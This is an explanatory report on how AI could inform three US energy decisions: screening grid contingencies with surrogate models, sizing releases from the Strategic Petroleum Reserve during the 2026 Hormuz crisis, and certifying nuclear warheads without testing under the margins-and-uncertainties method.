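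GridSearch uses a grid foundation model, a large model that developers train on many networks and conditions so that others can adapt it to particular tasks. A conventional solver starts each scenario from scratch and repeats its calculation until its answer satisfies the physical equations. Hamann explained that the foundation model instead learns directly how the network's layout and demand relate to the result. This makes it fast, but nothing guarantees that its answer satisfies the equations. Engineers can check this with little computation by putting the predicted voltages back into the equations and measuring how far the power at each point is from balancing.

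In September 2026 DOE awarded Brookhaven and its partners $14.2 million over three years to develop the model, called GridFM. It is meant to process a billion simulations of new demand in a day, according to ExecutiveGov's *BNL to Lead Development of AI-Based Electric Grid Model*. The partners include New York's grid operator and several utilities, which will supply real operating data.

Hamann called the model accurate and robust, but neither laboratory's claim included an error rate. Operators would most need the error rate on unfamiliar network layouts, because emergencies produce such layouts. On the morning of the Iberian blackout, operators reconnected ten 400 kV circuits, which left the network more tightly linked than planned for the day. By noon, a surrogate trained only on planned layouts would have been operating outside its training data.

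Developers can test for this by leaving whole layouts out of the training data, just as they can leave out whole storms. In 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released a public dataset for this purpose, PFΔ, with about 860,000 solved power-flow cases. Some have one or two elements out of service, and some are close to voltage collapse. A utility should still run the test on its own network, with layouts its operators have used in emergencies.

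Even an accurate power-flow surrogate would have missed much of what happened in Spain. Power-flow models normally calculate the state a grid settles into after a change. The Iberian grid never settled, and the outcome depended on the order in which protection systems tripped within about 20 seconds. Simulating that sequence requires a dynamic model, which is slower and needs the protection settings that investigators had trouble finding.

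### A million scenarios in seven minutes

Suppose an operator wants to know which pairs of failures would bring down the grid. A network with about 1,400 lines, transformers and generators has roughly a million pairs. If an exact solver takes 4 seconds per pair, checking them all on 100 processors would take about 11 hours, and by then the grid would be in a different state.

The operator can use a surrogate to decide which pairs the exact solver should check. Suppose the surrogate catches 99% of the dangerous pairs and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would miss one of the 100 dangerous pairs and flag the other 99, along with 9,999 harmless pairs. The exact solver could check these 10,098 pairs in just under 7 minutes.

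Fewer than 1% of the flagged pairs are dangerous, which is about the same as the share of alarms that were real in the earlier grid example. False alarms are much easier to tolerate here because each one takes four seconds of computing, whereas each one in the grid example led to a power cut.

The whole process is about 100 times faster than checking everything, however fast the surrogate is. A surrogate 1,000 times faster than the exact solver would add 40 seconds to the 7 minutes, and one 4,000 times faster would add 10. Making the surrogate four times faster therefore saves half a minute, while halving its false alarms saves more than three minutes. A buyer choosing between the two should prefer fewer false alarms, provided the surrogate still catches as many dangerous pairs.

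The same limit applies to GridFM's billion simulations. If the model wrongly flagged 1% of them, the exact solver would have to check ten million cases, which would take the same 100 processors more than four and a half days.

Whether missing one dangerous pair is acceptable depends partly on the alternative. In 7 minutes, the exact solver alone could check about 1% of the pairs. If engineers chose those pairs at random, they would find about one of the 100 dangerous ones. Experienced engineers would choose much better, but they would be unlikely to find 99. For a decision due in ten minutes, the surrogate is an improvement, as long as nobody treats an unflagged pair as safe.

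The 99% also has to hold for each kind of danger. Suppose that, of 100 dangerous pairs, 99 would overload a line and one would start a cascade of excessive voltage. A surrogate that detects only overloads could catch all 99, miss the cascade and still score 99%. Before April 2025, an engineer compiling test cases from European blackouts would have had no voltage cascade to include. The agency should therefore ask for results by type of failure and always use the exact solver for types with few test cases.

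The likelihood and severity of the missed pair also matter. Two lines on the same towers can fail together in one storm, but two distant transformers are very unlikely to. Operators can have the exact solver check a fixed list of the most probable and most damaging pairs, whatever the surrogate predicts, and checking 1,000 extra pairs takes 40 seconds.

The operator could also make the surrogate more cautious. Suppose that flagging 5% of harmless pairs instead of 1% raised its catch rate to 99.9%. The surrogate would then miss a dangerous pair in about one run out of ten, but the exact check would take 33 minutes. That setting would suit next-day planning but would be a poor choice during an emergency.

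Missing a pair is least acceptable when operators would use the result to justify a risky step, such as taking a line out of service or sending more power through a region. They can usually postpone such a step until the exact solver has checked every pair that involves the equipment in question. With 1,400 elements, each one belongs to 1,399 pairs, which the solver can check in about a minute.

Agencies also need to find out afterwards what the surrogate missed. In this example, a spot check of 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged pairs would have only about a 1% chance of including the missed one. Running the exact solver on the full list overnight would find it and add another dangerous case to the training data.

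### Warnings and rules

DOE warned about such tools before it began promoting them so strongly. In April 2024 its office for energy security and emergency response published an interim assessment of AI risks, which Hedreen (2024) reported. The office warned that faulty models, such as those that give more weight to economic gain than to reliability, could lead to bad outcomes whether they informed a decision or carried it out automatically. It considered this risk greatest when the grid was under stress, as in extreme weather. It also warned that attackers could corrupt a model by feeding it false data. By November 2026 the office's director was describing AI as a way to model a strained grid and strengthen its defences.

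The 2024 warning is still sound, and the two emergencies make it more specific. The stated temperature limits of power plants were wrong in Texas, and the assumed behaviour of generators was wrong in Spain. An AI system that used either as an input could have performed well on ordinary days and failed in the emergency, even without an attacker.

NERC published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time grid operations in 2024, but utilities are free to ignore its advice. NERC's reliability standards are binding, and they apply whether or not a control room uses AI. They require transmission operators to assess the state of the grid at least once every 30 minutes and to have a process for dealing with poor data and poor analysis. The seven-minute screening fits within that limit, but the more cautious 33-minute version takes too long.

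A utility could use the second requirement to govern a surrogate without waiting for rules on AI. Its process could specify that operators stop relying on the surrogate when the network's layout is outside the tested set, when the predicted voltages fail the balance check, or when live data from a large plant is missing. They would then return to the exact solver and a short list of the most important failures. The first condition could have applied from about 11:10 on 28 April 2025, more than an hour before the collapse.

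## Deciding on a release from the oil reserve

Governments usually have days to decide on an oil release and months to adjust it, so they can study an AI suggestion far more carefully than a grid operator can. But they have very few past cases to check the suggestion against, and those cases are a poor guide to the 2026 crisis, which the IEA calls the largest supply disruption in the history of the oil market.

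### From legal finding to delivery

Congress created the Strategic Petroleum Reserve in 1975 through the Energy Policy and Conservation Act. Under that law, the president can order a sale after finding that a severe interruption of energy supplies, or the country's obligations to the International Energy Agency, require one. According to *Energy Security* (2026), a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, the president can choose when to sell and how much.

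Originally, the danger was that the country would run short of imported oil. The United States became a net exporter of petroleum in 2020, so a foreign war now hurts it mainly by raising prices. An official considering a release therefore has to judge how much economic damage it would prevent, which is harder than measuring a supply shortfall.

In a joint release, IEA members agree on a total and each contributes roughly in proportion to its oil consumption. The country pledges that the IEA (2026) published in March add up to 426 million barrels, of which the US pledged 172.2 million, or 40.4%. The US amount followed almost automatically from the total, so the decision a model could have informed was how large the total should be.

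DOE can then sell the oil or lend it. After a sale, DOE needs money from Congress to refill the reserve, and little oil went back after the 2022 sales. In an exchange, a company borrows oil and later returns it with extra barrels as a premium. DOE used exchanges for the 2026 release, and the energy secretary can also arrange them without a joint release. The Department of Energy's *The United States Energy Department Continues Execution of Strategic Reserve Release Commitments* (2026) reports a 25% premium on DOE's earlier exchanges.

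That premium contains some information about future prices. Ignoring storage and interest, a company that borrows a barrel worth $100 and returns 1.25 barrels breaks even if oil costs $80 a barrel when it returns the oil to DOE. Companies that accepted these terms could probably buy oil for later delivery for at least a fifth less than the current price. But the premium doesn't measure the risk to the country while the oil is out of the reserve.

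DOE has to be ready to begin deliveries within 13 days of an order. Workers pump water into the bottom of a salt cavern, which pushes the oil up through a well and into commercial pipelines. Buyers may not want all the oil offered. In January 1991, the president ordered the sale of 34 million barrels, but only half sold, according to Reuters' *How Have Past Presidents Tapped Strategic Reserves in War?* (2026).

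### The release of 2026

The war with Iran began on 28 February. Brent crude, the international benchmark, briefly reached about $119 a barrel on 9 March, according to Report's *IEA members agree to release emergency oil reserves amid Mideast conflict* (2026). By 11 March, exports through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about 20 million barrels of oil a day in 2025, had fallen to less than a tenth of their pre-war level. The IEA's members then agreed unanimously to release 400 million barrels.

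That total equals 20 days of normal flow through the strait. The US share, 172 million barrels over 120 days, comes to 1.43 million barrels a day, or about 7% of the normal flow. The release could give ships time to return or consumers time to cut their use, but it could not take the place of normal shipments through the strait.

Oil left the reserve more slowly than even the planned rate. *Oil in US Strategic Petroleum Reserve falls to lowest level since 1983* (Revell, 2026) reports that the reserve held about 415 million barrels in March and 298.7 million by 10 August. It fell by an average of about 0.8 million barrels a day, little more than half the planned rate. The 120 days would have ended in mid-July, but DOE was still inviting bids for the last 40 million barrels in late September. A model that assumed the release would follow the announced schedule would have overestimated the extra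 US supply over those months by about 80%.

By early October the reserve was down to about 284 million barrels, according to UA.News' *IEA accelerates oil reserve release amid tight diesel market* (2026). Diesel had become the most urgent problem because the wars in Iran and Ukraine had damaged refineries and disrupted tankers. On 2 October the G7 leaders promised up to 100 million barrels of diesel and other oil over four months. Five days later, IEA members backed a faster release with priority for diesel.

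Members had promised most, and possibly all, of those 100 million barrels in March. They had already released about 325 million of the 426 million barrels on the IEA's March list, which left 101 million. Geo News' *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release, says 100m barrels still to come* (2026) reports that JPMorgan analysts reached the same conclusion and that Germany's economy ministry described its share as a volume already set in March.

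The remaining doubt concerns 28 million barrels on the March list that came from extra production, mainly in Canada, rather than from stocks. If the 325 million counts only stocks, about a quarter of October's 100 million was new. The IEA's governing board confirmed on 15 October that the total would exceed 400 million barrels because some members had released more than they pledged and others intended to, according to Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026).

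An AI system that summarised the news in October could easily have counted the same barrels twice. Staff can prevent this by recording in a ledger whether each barrel has been pledged, awarded to a company or delivered, and counting only delivered barrels as supply.

In November the IEA reported that 349 million barrels had reached the market and that members planned to release another 71 million by the end of February 2027. Boursorama's *Les libérations de pétrole provenant des stocks d'urgence de l'AIE devraient s'accélérer* puts the expected total at about 420 million, including 37 million still to come from the US reserve. By December the US reserve had fallen to 270.458 million barrels, almost exactly the level of August 1982, when weekly records began. Analysts expected it to fall to about 240 million, according to Scripps News' *US emergency oil stockpile plunges to lows not seen since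 1982*.

### How long the disruption will last

A release that makes sense in a six-month crisis may be wasteful in a two-week one. In 2019, an attack on Saudi Arabia stopped more than half of its crude output. President Trump offered to use the reserve but never had to, because production recovered quickly. In 2022, President Biden ordered the release of 180 million barrels after Russia invaded Ukraine. Bob McNally, who runs the consultancy Rapidan Energy Group, told CNN, in a story carried by Scripps News, that this was too much, because the war interrupted less oil than traders had feared.

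The 2026 disruption lasted much longer. Schuler (2026) reports in *IEA Moves to Accelerate Oil Reserve Releases as Hormuz Crisis Drags On* that oil flows through Hormuz were back to 10.9 million barrels a day in September, a little over half the normal level, but that attacks on ships intensified in October.

A list of IEA releases omits the 2019 case, so a model trained only on releases would learn nothing from crises that ended without one. Analysts should train it on every serious disruption, including those in which governments waited. That would give them more cases, though still perhaps only a few dozen, with very different causes.

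Even good forecasts of supply and demand can change quickly. In October 2026 the IEA expected demand to exceed supply by an average of 1.7 million barrels a day over the year. A month later it had cut that estimate to 685,000, according to *من يعيد ملء احتياطيات النفط؟* (2026), an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Over a year, the difference is about 370 million barrels, nearly as much as the release agreed in March.

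Part of the problem is that oil stocks are hard to measure. The IEA estimated, as Schuler reports, that the stocks it can observe shrank by 509 million barrels between the outbreak of the war and the end of September. The data company Kpler, which uses satellite images, later estimated a fall of about 370 million barrels since the start of March. The head of Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, put the total withdrawn from global stocks at more than a billion barrels. The three estimates cover different dates and kinds of stock, but an official who needs to know how much oil is left in global stocks would struggle to reconcile them. AI could help by analysing images of storage tanks and matching tankers to their cargoes, because analysts can check many of the results against later customs and company records.

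### What a release does to the price

In the simplest calculation, analysts divide the extra supply, as a share of the market, by an elasticity, which measures how strongly supply and demand together respond to price. Before the war the world used about 101 million barrels a day, so an extra 1.43 million is about 1.4% of the market. This would lower the price by roughly 14% with an illustrative elasticity of 0.1, but by only 7% with an elasticity of 0.2. The estimate depends heavily on the elasticity, which is hard to measure in a crisis because consumers and producers may not respond as they usually do.

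Econometricians can instead try to estimate the effect from past releases. One method, the event study, compares prices shortly before and after an announcement. The result can be unreliable, as the announcement of 11 March 2026 shows. Several tankers were attacked at about the same time, and Brent rose above $100 in after-hours trading, according to *U.S. to Release 172 Million SPR Barrels* (Schuler, 2026). An analyst who looked only at that evening might conclude that the release had raised the price. One who started from the $119 peak two days earlier might credit the release with a fall of nearly $20, although other news also moved the market in between.

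Traders may also expect a release before governments announce it, and much of the effect then comes too early for an event study to capture. A week after the decision, the IEA's director, Fatih Birol, argued that it had helped limit the rise in prices, according to 2 News' *Oil Prices*. He may be right, but nobody can observe what the price would have been without the release.

A more ambitious method fits a model of world production, demand and storage to decades of monthly data, then estimates how prices would have moved without each release. The data cover hundreds of months but only a handful of large emergency releases, so estimates of their effect depend on those few cases. The four US releases coordinated with the IEA before 2026 ranged from 11 million barrels after Hurricane Katrina in 2005 to 180 million in 2022. If companies store some of the released oil in their own tanks, the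 release will also affect the price less than if all of it were used right away.

Machine learning can search for more complicated patterns in the same data, but this makes it easier for a model to fit the few releases perfectly without learning anything that applies to other cases. Even a perfect record on six releases would be weak evidence that the model works.

The US reserve holds only crude, but the shortage in late 2026 was mainly of diesel. In November the IEA expected world oil supply to exceed demand by about 1.7 million barrels a day in the last quarter, yet diesel remained scarce because refineries could not make enough of it. Releasing crude in that situation would do little for drivers of diesel trucks. A release could appear successful in a model that forecasts only the Brent price, even while the diesel shortage that worries ministers continues.

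### What a barrel is worth if kept for later

Oil released today is not available for a worse crisis next year. The economist Thomas Teisberg addressed this tradeoff in *A Dynamic Programming Model of the U.S. Strategic Petroleum Reserve* (1981). He used stochastic dynamic programming, which compares the benefit of releasing oil now with the average benefit of having it later, across all the ways the market might develop.

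Let S be the oil in the reserve, m the state of the market (calm or disrupted, for example) and u the amount released in this period. B(u, m) is the benefit of that release. The value of the reserve is then

V(S, m) = the largest possible value of B(u, m) + β × E[V(S − u, m′)]

Here m′ is the state of the market in the next period, E is the probability-weighted average over the possible states, and β is a discount for waiting. The release u cannot exceed the oil in the reserve or the amount the wells can deliver in one period. A computer solves the equation backwards, from the last period to the first.

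In an invented case, a crisis has begun and the reserve holds 300 million usable barrels. There are two periods and no discounting. The first 100 million barrels released now would prevent $12 billion of damage beyond the cost of replacing the oil, the second $8 billion and the third $4 billion. The crisis worsens in the second period with probability q, and each release is then worth twice as much. If it doesn't worsen, the remaining oil brings no benefit.

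The calculation starts with the second period, when the government releases whatever is left if the crisis worsens. In that case, 100 million remaining barrels are worth $24 billion, 200 million are worth $40 billion and 300 million are worth $48 billion. Multiplying these values by q and adding the benefit of the first release gives the totals below, in billions of dollars.

| Released now (million barrels) | q = 10% | q = 30% | q = 70% |
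|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 24.0 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| 200 | 22.4 | 27.2 | 36.8 |
| 100 | 16.0 | 24.0 | 40.0 |
| 0 | 4.8 | 14.4 | 33.6 |

The government should release everything if q is below one in six, 200 million barrels if q is between one in six and one in two, and 100 million if q is above one in two. If two of six comparable past crises had worsened in this way, a 95% confidence interval for q would run from 4% to 78%, which is consistent with all three release sizes.

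The model can still help an official who has no idea of q. Anywhere in that interval, releasing 200 million barrels comes within about $4.5 billion of the best choice. Releasing everything could fall short by about $19 billion, and releasing only 100 million barrels by about $10 billion. The official therefore has a reason to release 200 million barrels, as long as the estimated benefits are roughly right.

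Models used in practice have more periods and market states, which makes them slow to solve. Reinforcement learning, in which an AI system improves its choices by trial and error in a simulation, can find good approximate answers. But the system learns from crises that its developers invented, with probabilities they chose, so training it on more simulated wars would not show how likely a real one is.

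An exchange changes the calculation because the government gets back more oil than it lent. In March, Energy Secretary Chris Wright promised that about 200 million barrels would be returned within a year for the 172 million being lent. The extra barrels help only if the next crisis comes after the oil is returned.

### How fast the caverns can deliver

Withdrawal limits can reverse the argument for keeping oil. If the wells in the invented case could deliver only 100 million barrels per period, the government should release 100 million in the first period, whatever the value of q. The reserve would still hold more than the wells could deliver in the second period, so holding back the first 100 million would gain nothing.

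DOE designed the real reserve to deliver 4.4 million barrels a day for up to 90 days. In December 2025 it estimated that the sites could deliver only 2.7 million, or 61% of the design rate, according to GAO. Construction had shut down the Big Hill site in Texas, and low stocks limited two of the other three. Outages had also made more than a quarter of the oil unavailable. The estimated rate was still well above the 1.43 million barrels a day planned in March, so limited pumping capacity alone probably doesn't explain the slow release.

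Andy Lipow, an oil consultant, told CNN in a story carried by Scripps News that withdrawals will slow as the caverns empty. Analysts disagree about how much more oil DOE can withdraw without damaging the caverns. The reserve's headline figure is therefore misleading, because the last 100 million barrels may come out much more slowly than the first.

The water that pushes the oil out also dissolves some of the salt, which widens the cavern and thins the walls between neighbouring caverns. DOE designed its caverns for up to five full drawdowns. Sandia, which advises DOE on the reserve's geology, reported that at the end of 2024, 47 of the 60 caverns could still take at least four more. Three at the Bayou Choctaw site in Louisiana had only one left.

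The wells are a bigger worry. Oil and gas wells have an average design life of 20 to 30 years, and all but one of the reserve's wells are at least 38 years old. A 2023 survey found moderate to severe deformation in more than 70% of the wells at Big Hill. At West Hackberry in Louisiana, most caverns have only one well, so a failure would cut off the oil below it.

AI is more promising for this engineering problem than for forecasting a war. Engineers have pressure readings and surveys from many wells, and they can check a prediction by inspecting the well. A model could help them choose which wells to inspect first or which caverns to draw on. But serious failures are rare even here. A well at the Bryan Mound site in Texas failed in May 2024 without warning signs, and DOE and its partners estimated the loss at up to 400,000 barrels. If the existing instruments recorded nothing unusual beforehand,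 no model could have found a warning in their readings. DOE would need new sensors, or surveys more often than the normal interval of five to ten years.

### A reserve without a target

GAO's review suggests that DOE has not done the planning that such models need. Congress has set no target for the size of the reserve, although GAO recommended one in 2018. DOE completed its last long-term strategic review in 2016 and has since drafted several others but finished none. It set the required maximum withdrawal rate in 1996, when the United States depended much more on imported oil.

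Without a target, analysts have no agreed value to assign to the remaining oil. The Trump administration wants to refill the reserve to its capacity of about 680 million barrels, but existing law requires DOE to sell another 92.6 million by 2031. In a dynamic programming model, refilling implies a high value for stored oil and selling implies a much lower one. Analysts could calculate the best release under each plan, but they can't choose between the plans for Congress.

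DOE also never formally evaluated the 2022 release, the largest in the reserve's history, even though it had evaluated much smaller test sales. During the release, staff had to make repeated emergency repairs and negotiate with commercial terminals to take the extra oil. Officials told GAO that a written evaluation would be useful but that other demands had come first. Large releases are so rare that losing the details of one is a serious waste of evidence. A record of planned and actual flows, breakdowns and delays in 2022 could have given planners in 2026 a better basis for planning than the announced 120 days.

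DOE agreed with GAO's recommendations. It is also developing proposals for "codified triggers", rules written in advance for when to release oil. Analysts could test such rules on past data before anyone adopts them. For instance, a trigger based only on lost production could have led to a release in September 2019, shortly before Saudi output recovered. Requiring the loss to last two weeks would have avoided that false alarm but delayed a decision in March 2026, when governments acted after eleven days. AI could run thousands of such comparisons, but weighing false alarms against delays would remain a political decision.

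### What AI can inform and what politics decides

The IEA's March announcements and DOE's September notice give volumes and schedules but do not mention any model, AI or otherwise, used to arrive at the 400-million-barrel figure. Either body may have used one without saying so.

DOE may do best to start using AI on the reserve's smaller exchanges. It has made more than a dozen of these in response to hurricanes, blocked pipelines and other domestic emergencies. In October 2026 it offered up to 400,000 barrels to a Phillips 66 refinery in Louisiana whose crude deliveries had been interrupted, according to Report's *US to release up to 400,000 barrels of oil from strategic reserve* (2026). A model could estimate how many days of crude such a refinery has left and which cavern can supply it soonest. Staff would learn within weeks whether the estimates were right, and a mistake would do little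 harm compared with one in a release of 172 million barrels.

In a large release, AI can help analysts track tankers and stocks, compare withdrawal plans and show how the best choice changes with the assumed length of the disruption. That length depends on decisions by Iran, the United States and Israel, and on whether shipowners and insurers trust a ceasefire. Those governments may change their plans in response to the release, which makes old data even less reliable. An official should ask for results for several possible lengths and distrust any single predicted date for the reopening of Hormuz.

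Politics also shaped the amounts. The G7 made its promise in October after Trump threatened to ban diesel exports, and Al Bayan reports that his administration wanted lower fuel prices before the congressional elections of 3 November. The European Commission insisted on staying within the amount agreed in March. Wright complained that several European countries had released only a fraction of what they had pledged.

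Kpler had predicted that political interest in the releases would fade after the elections. Instead, the IEA's November schedule set releases at about twice the pace of September and October, even though the IEA now expected an oil surplus. Continued diesel shortages are one plausible reason, and governments were also still delivering the releases they had promised in the spring. A model trained to recommend releases from market data alone would probably have recommended holding back crude and releasing diesel. Officials could have used that recommendation to question the schedule, since the 37 million barrels still due from the US reserve were all crude.

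## Judging nuclear weapons without explosive tests

The United States has not conducted an explosive nuclear test since 1992, so its three weapons laboratories base their judgements on inspections, partial experiments and calculations. DOE wants AI to help with this work.

### How the laboratories judge a warhead

Every year, staff withdraw a few warheads of each type from service, take them apart and look for corrosion, cracks and other changes. This process, known as surveillance, usually finds common defects but often misses rare ones. Suppose, for illustration, that inspectors examine 11 warheads of one type each year and that a defect affects one in ten warheads of that type. They have a 69% chance of finding it in the first year and a 90% chance within two. If the defect affects only one in a hundred, their chance within two years is about 20%.

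Sandia works mainly on non-nuclear parts and can usually test enough full-size components to calculate failure rates. Los Alamos and Livermore, which design the part that produces the nuclear explosion, can reproduce only pieces of the process. In underground subcritical experiments in Nevada, scientists use chemical explosives to put plutonium under extreme pressure without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. At Livermore's National Ignition Facility, they fire lasers at tiny targets to create temperatures and pressures like those in a nuclear explosion. NNSA administrator Williams (2026) reported in *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams* that an April 2025 shot released 8.6 megajoules of energy after the lasers delivered 2.08 megajoules to the target.

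Scientists combine this evidence in computer simulations. They compare the simulations with old nuclear tests and new partial experiments, then calculate how an ageing or altered warhead would behave. Livermore's El Capitan, the main computer for this work, can perform 1.8 quintillion calculations a second. The laboratory directors draw on all this evidence in their yearly letters to the energy secretary.

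### Where urgency comes in

A defect found in service can leave less time for a decision than the yearly letter allows. The laboratory opens what it calls a significant finding investigation, and military commanders may need to know whether they can still rely on that type of warhead before scientists have had time to arrange a new experiment.

Production deadlines add another kind of pressure. Williams told Congress that NNSA would now see itself as an organisation focused on production, not solely as a scientific steward of existing weapons. He wants Los Alamos to make at least 100 pits, the plutonium cores of warheads, by the end of 2028. That is about 37 a year from his testimony in April 2026, more than the 30 a year that the laboratory's main production project is meant to reach first. NNSA also intends to demonstrate new kinds of weapon within two years and deliver them to the military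 within another two.

There is also political pressure to resume testing. In October 2025 President Trump ordered the military to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the Department of Energy, not the military, tests nuclear weapons, and that later statements by senior officials did not clarify what the order meant. If the president asks whether tests are technically necessary, the laboratories will need an answer they can defend.

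### Margins and uncertainties

Since 2001 the laboratories have based part of that answer on a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). In *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*, a 2005 review by JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the government, Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues explain the method using a car engine. A spark needs a minimum energy to ignite the fuel. The engine runs almost normally above that minimum but doesn't run at all below it. JASON calls this sudden drop a cliff. It uses the term "gate" for a step that either succeeds or fails, and a warhead has to pass a series of gates.

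For each gate, scientists estimate the margin, M, between expected performance and the point of failure, and the uncertainty, U, in that margin. Confidence requires M/U to be well above 1.

Suppose the full simulation gives M = 3 and U = 1.5, in arbitrary units, so M/U is 2. Scientists then replace the simulation with a surrogate model that has its own error of 1.5. If the two errors are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which makes U about 2.12. If they are in the same direction, they add up to 3. The last column of the table assumes that errors follow a bell curve and that U is one standard deviation.

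| Calculation | U | M/U | Chance of failing at this gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full simulation | 1.5 | 2 | 2.3% |
| Surrogate, independent errors | 2.12 | 1.41 | 7.9% |
| Surrogate, errors that add | 3 | 1 | 16% |

Scientists need evidence before they treat the errors of a surrogate and its simulation as independent, because both may be weakest where experimental data is thinnest. Assuming independence gives a better ratio and allows a less accurate surrogate. To keep the ratio above 1.9, the surrogate's error must stay below about 0.49 if the errors are independent, but below 0.08 if they add.

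Scientists can avoid most of this loss by using the surrogate only for screening, as in the grid example, and running the full simulation on the worrying cases. For those cases, U no longer includes the surrogate's error.

The ratio also depends on how it is defined. JASON subtracts U from the margin before dividing, which turns the 2 in this example into 1. If errors follow a bell curve, a ratio above 2 on JASON's definition means the chance of failure is less than 0.2%, while a ratio of 2 on the definition used here means it is 2.3%. An official who receives a ratio without its definition could misjudge the risk by a factor of more than ten.

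The chance of failure also depends on the shape of the curve. If large deviations are much more common than a bell curve implies, as in the Lorentzian distribution that JASON mentions, a ratio of 2 can mean a 15% chance of failure. A warhead also has to pass every gate. Under a bell curve, with ten gates at a ratio of 2 and independent errors, the chance of failing at least one is about 21%. At a ratio of 3 it is 1.3%. The numbers for real warheads may be very different, and the laboratories keep them secret.

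### Errors that nobody included

U covers only the errors that somebody has thought of. Suppose the simulation omits an ageing effect that has lowered a warhead's performance by 2 units. The calculated ratio is still 2, but the true margin is 1 and the true ratio is 0.67, which means a 25% chance of failure. If AI helps scientists reduce U from 1.5 to 1, the calculated ratio will rise to 3 while the true margin remains 1.

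JASON therefore called it critical for the laboratories to use a formal process to identify every failure mode and gate. The National Academies' *Evaluation of QMU Methodology* (2009) judged the method sound and valuable but found the list of gates and their margins still incomplete. It also recommended that the yearly assessment report M and U for every gate critical to a warhead's performance. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2006) criticised how NNSA managed the work, because the agency had no clear set of milestones for the method and no formal requirements for technical reviews.

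JASON also suggested a crude way to estimate how often experts overlook something. The United States had conducted nearly 1,200 nuclear tests since 1945. From conversations with laboratory staff, JASON guessed that about 24, or 2%, had confounded the people who planned them. It proposed that an outside historian make a proper count. JASON thought 2% was probably too high for today's weapons, which have been tested and analyzed more carefully than earlier generations.

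If the chance of such a surprise were 2%, better calculations would soon stop helping. Raising the ratio at a single gate from 2 to 3 would reduce the calculated chance of failure from 2.3% to 0.1%. With surprises included, the total would fall only from about 4.2% to 2.1%, nearly all of it due to surprises.

The laboratories accepted some criticisms and disputed others. An informal NNSA review in 2003 and 2004 found that the laboratories had not shown, even in principle, how to calculate the overall probability that a weapon would work. It also reported hostility among designers to quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). Laboratory managers told JASON that parts of the review were misinformed and that their staff were committed to QMU. They also objected that the review treated QMU as statistics, although there were too few test results for ordinary statistical analysis, and that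 it contained little about margins.

The point about statistics is fair, but it also means M/U is partly expert judgement expressed as a number. Sandia tried to put the method on a firmer footing, and *Toward a More Rigorous Application of Margins and Uncertainties* (Diegert, Klenke and colleagues, 2007) set out a framework for the laboratory's own work. Even so, a senior Sandia manager told the National Academies soon afterwards that the quantification of uncertainty was "a goal at this point, not a reality". That remark is almost two decades old, and secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell how much has improved.

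### What AI is supposed to do

The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) lists AI agents and models to speed up stockpile stewardship, and generative AI for engineering design in the nuclear enterprise. In October 2025 the nominee to run NNSA's weapons programmes told senators that the agency was already using AI in warhead modernisation, according to The Washington Times (2025). In January 2025 OpenAI announced that its reasoning language models would run on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer, for researchers at all three weapons laboratories.

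The Genesis Mission's first list of challenges, in February 2026, included an "enterprise twin" that would link weapon design models at the laboratories with models of the production plants. A later list, the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, adds the goal of cutting the time needed to develop and certify nuclear and conventional weapons from years to months. AI would turn written requirements into simulation set-ups, design informative experiments and pick out the results that most need an expert's attention. The department says weapon professionals will remain responsible for high-consequence technical judgement. The weapons challenges include targets for speed but give no figures for accuracy.

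The table shows how staff could check each use, and where only a nuclear explosion would settle the matter.

| Use of AI | What staff can check it against | What they cannot check without a nuclear test |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate for a physics simulation | The full simulation, old tests and partial experiments | Whether the full simulation is right in conditions that no old test covered |
| Choice of experiments | How far each experiment reduced the uncertainty | Whether an effect that appears only in a nuclear explosion is missing |
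| Inspection of parts | Parts that staff cut open and measure | Whether a flaw that inspectors consider harmless would affect the explosion |
| Design of components and materials | The full simulation and laboratory tests | Whether the complete new weapon would perform as expected |
| Conversion of old records into data | The original paper and film | Anything that the instruments did not record at the time |
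| Language model that sets up simulations or drafts documents | The written requirements, the sources and a second set-up by hand | Whether a weapon that meets the requirements on paper would work |

Choosing experiments is among the more promising uses of AI. Suppose the U of 1.5 comes from two independent errors, one of 1.2 and one of 0.9. An experiment that halved the larger error would raise the ratio from 2 to 2.8, while one that halved the smaller would raise it only to 2.3. Experiments are expensive, so a system that reliably found the better one would be valuable. But it can rank only the uncertainties in its models, so scientists should keep some experiments for their own ideas, including ones the AI rates as uninformative.

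Using AI to inspect parts could reduce the evidence that the AI is accurate. The department hopes that detecting anomalies during production will greatly reduce the need for qualification tests, in which engineers show that a material or part meets its requirements. But engineers would also use those tests to learn whether the AI had passed a bad part. If they cut open ten parts that the AI had passed and found no defects, up to 26% of the passed parts could still be defective, at 95% confidence. Only about 100 pits are due by the end of 2028, so engineers could not destroy enough of them to get a much better estimate. They would have to rely on other measurements, such as X-rays.

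Expert review is also limited because few of the people who check the AI's work can have taken part in a nuclear test. A designer who joined a laboratory at 25 in 1992 would now be 59. In 2004, some senior designers warned JASON that younger colleagues were turning to simulations instead of learning to understand the old test data. AI that sets up and interprets simulations could strengthen that habit, unless new designers also have to predict the results of old tests themselves.

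Starting in fiscal year 2026, the U.S. Code allows NNSA to spend its AI funds only on its nuclear security missions. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee has asked for briefings on AI in weapons design and stewardship, and on NNSA's readiness to conduct an explosive test.

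### New designs are further from the old tests

The National Academies concluded that the laboratories could in principle certify a new warhead without a nuclear test if its design was sufficiently "close" to tested designs, and urged the laboratories to find ways to measure closeness. Whether a design is close enough is a question about distribution shift, because the old tests can support a new design only where it resembles the tested ones.

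JASON noted that the laboratories could not rebuild old weapons exactly as they were first made, partly for environmental reasons. A newly made pit probably differs slightly from the tested designs, and a new kind of weapon may differ much more. AI is therefore likely to save the most time on designs for which the laboratories have the least evidence.

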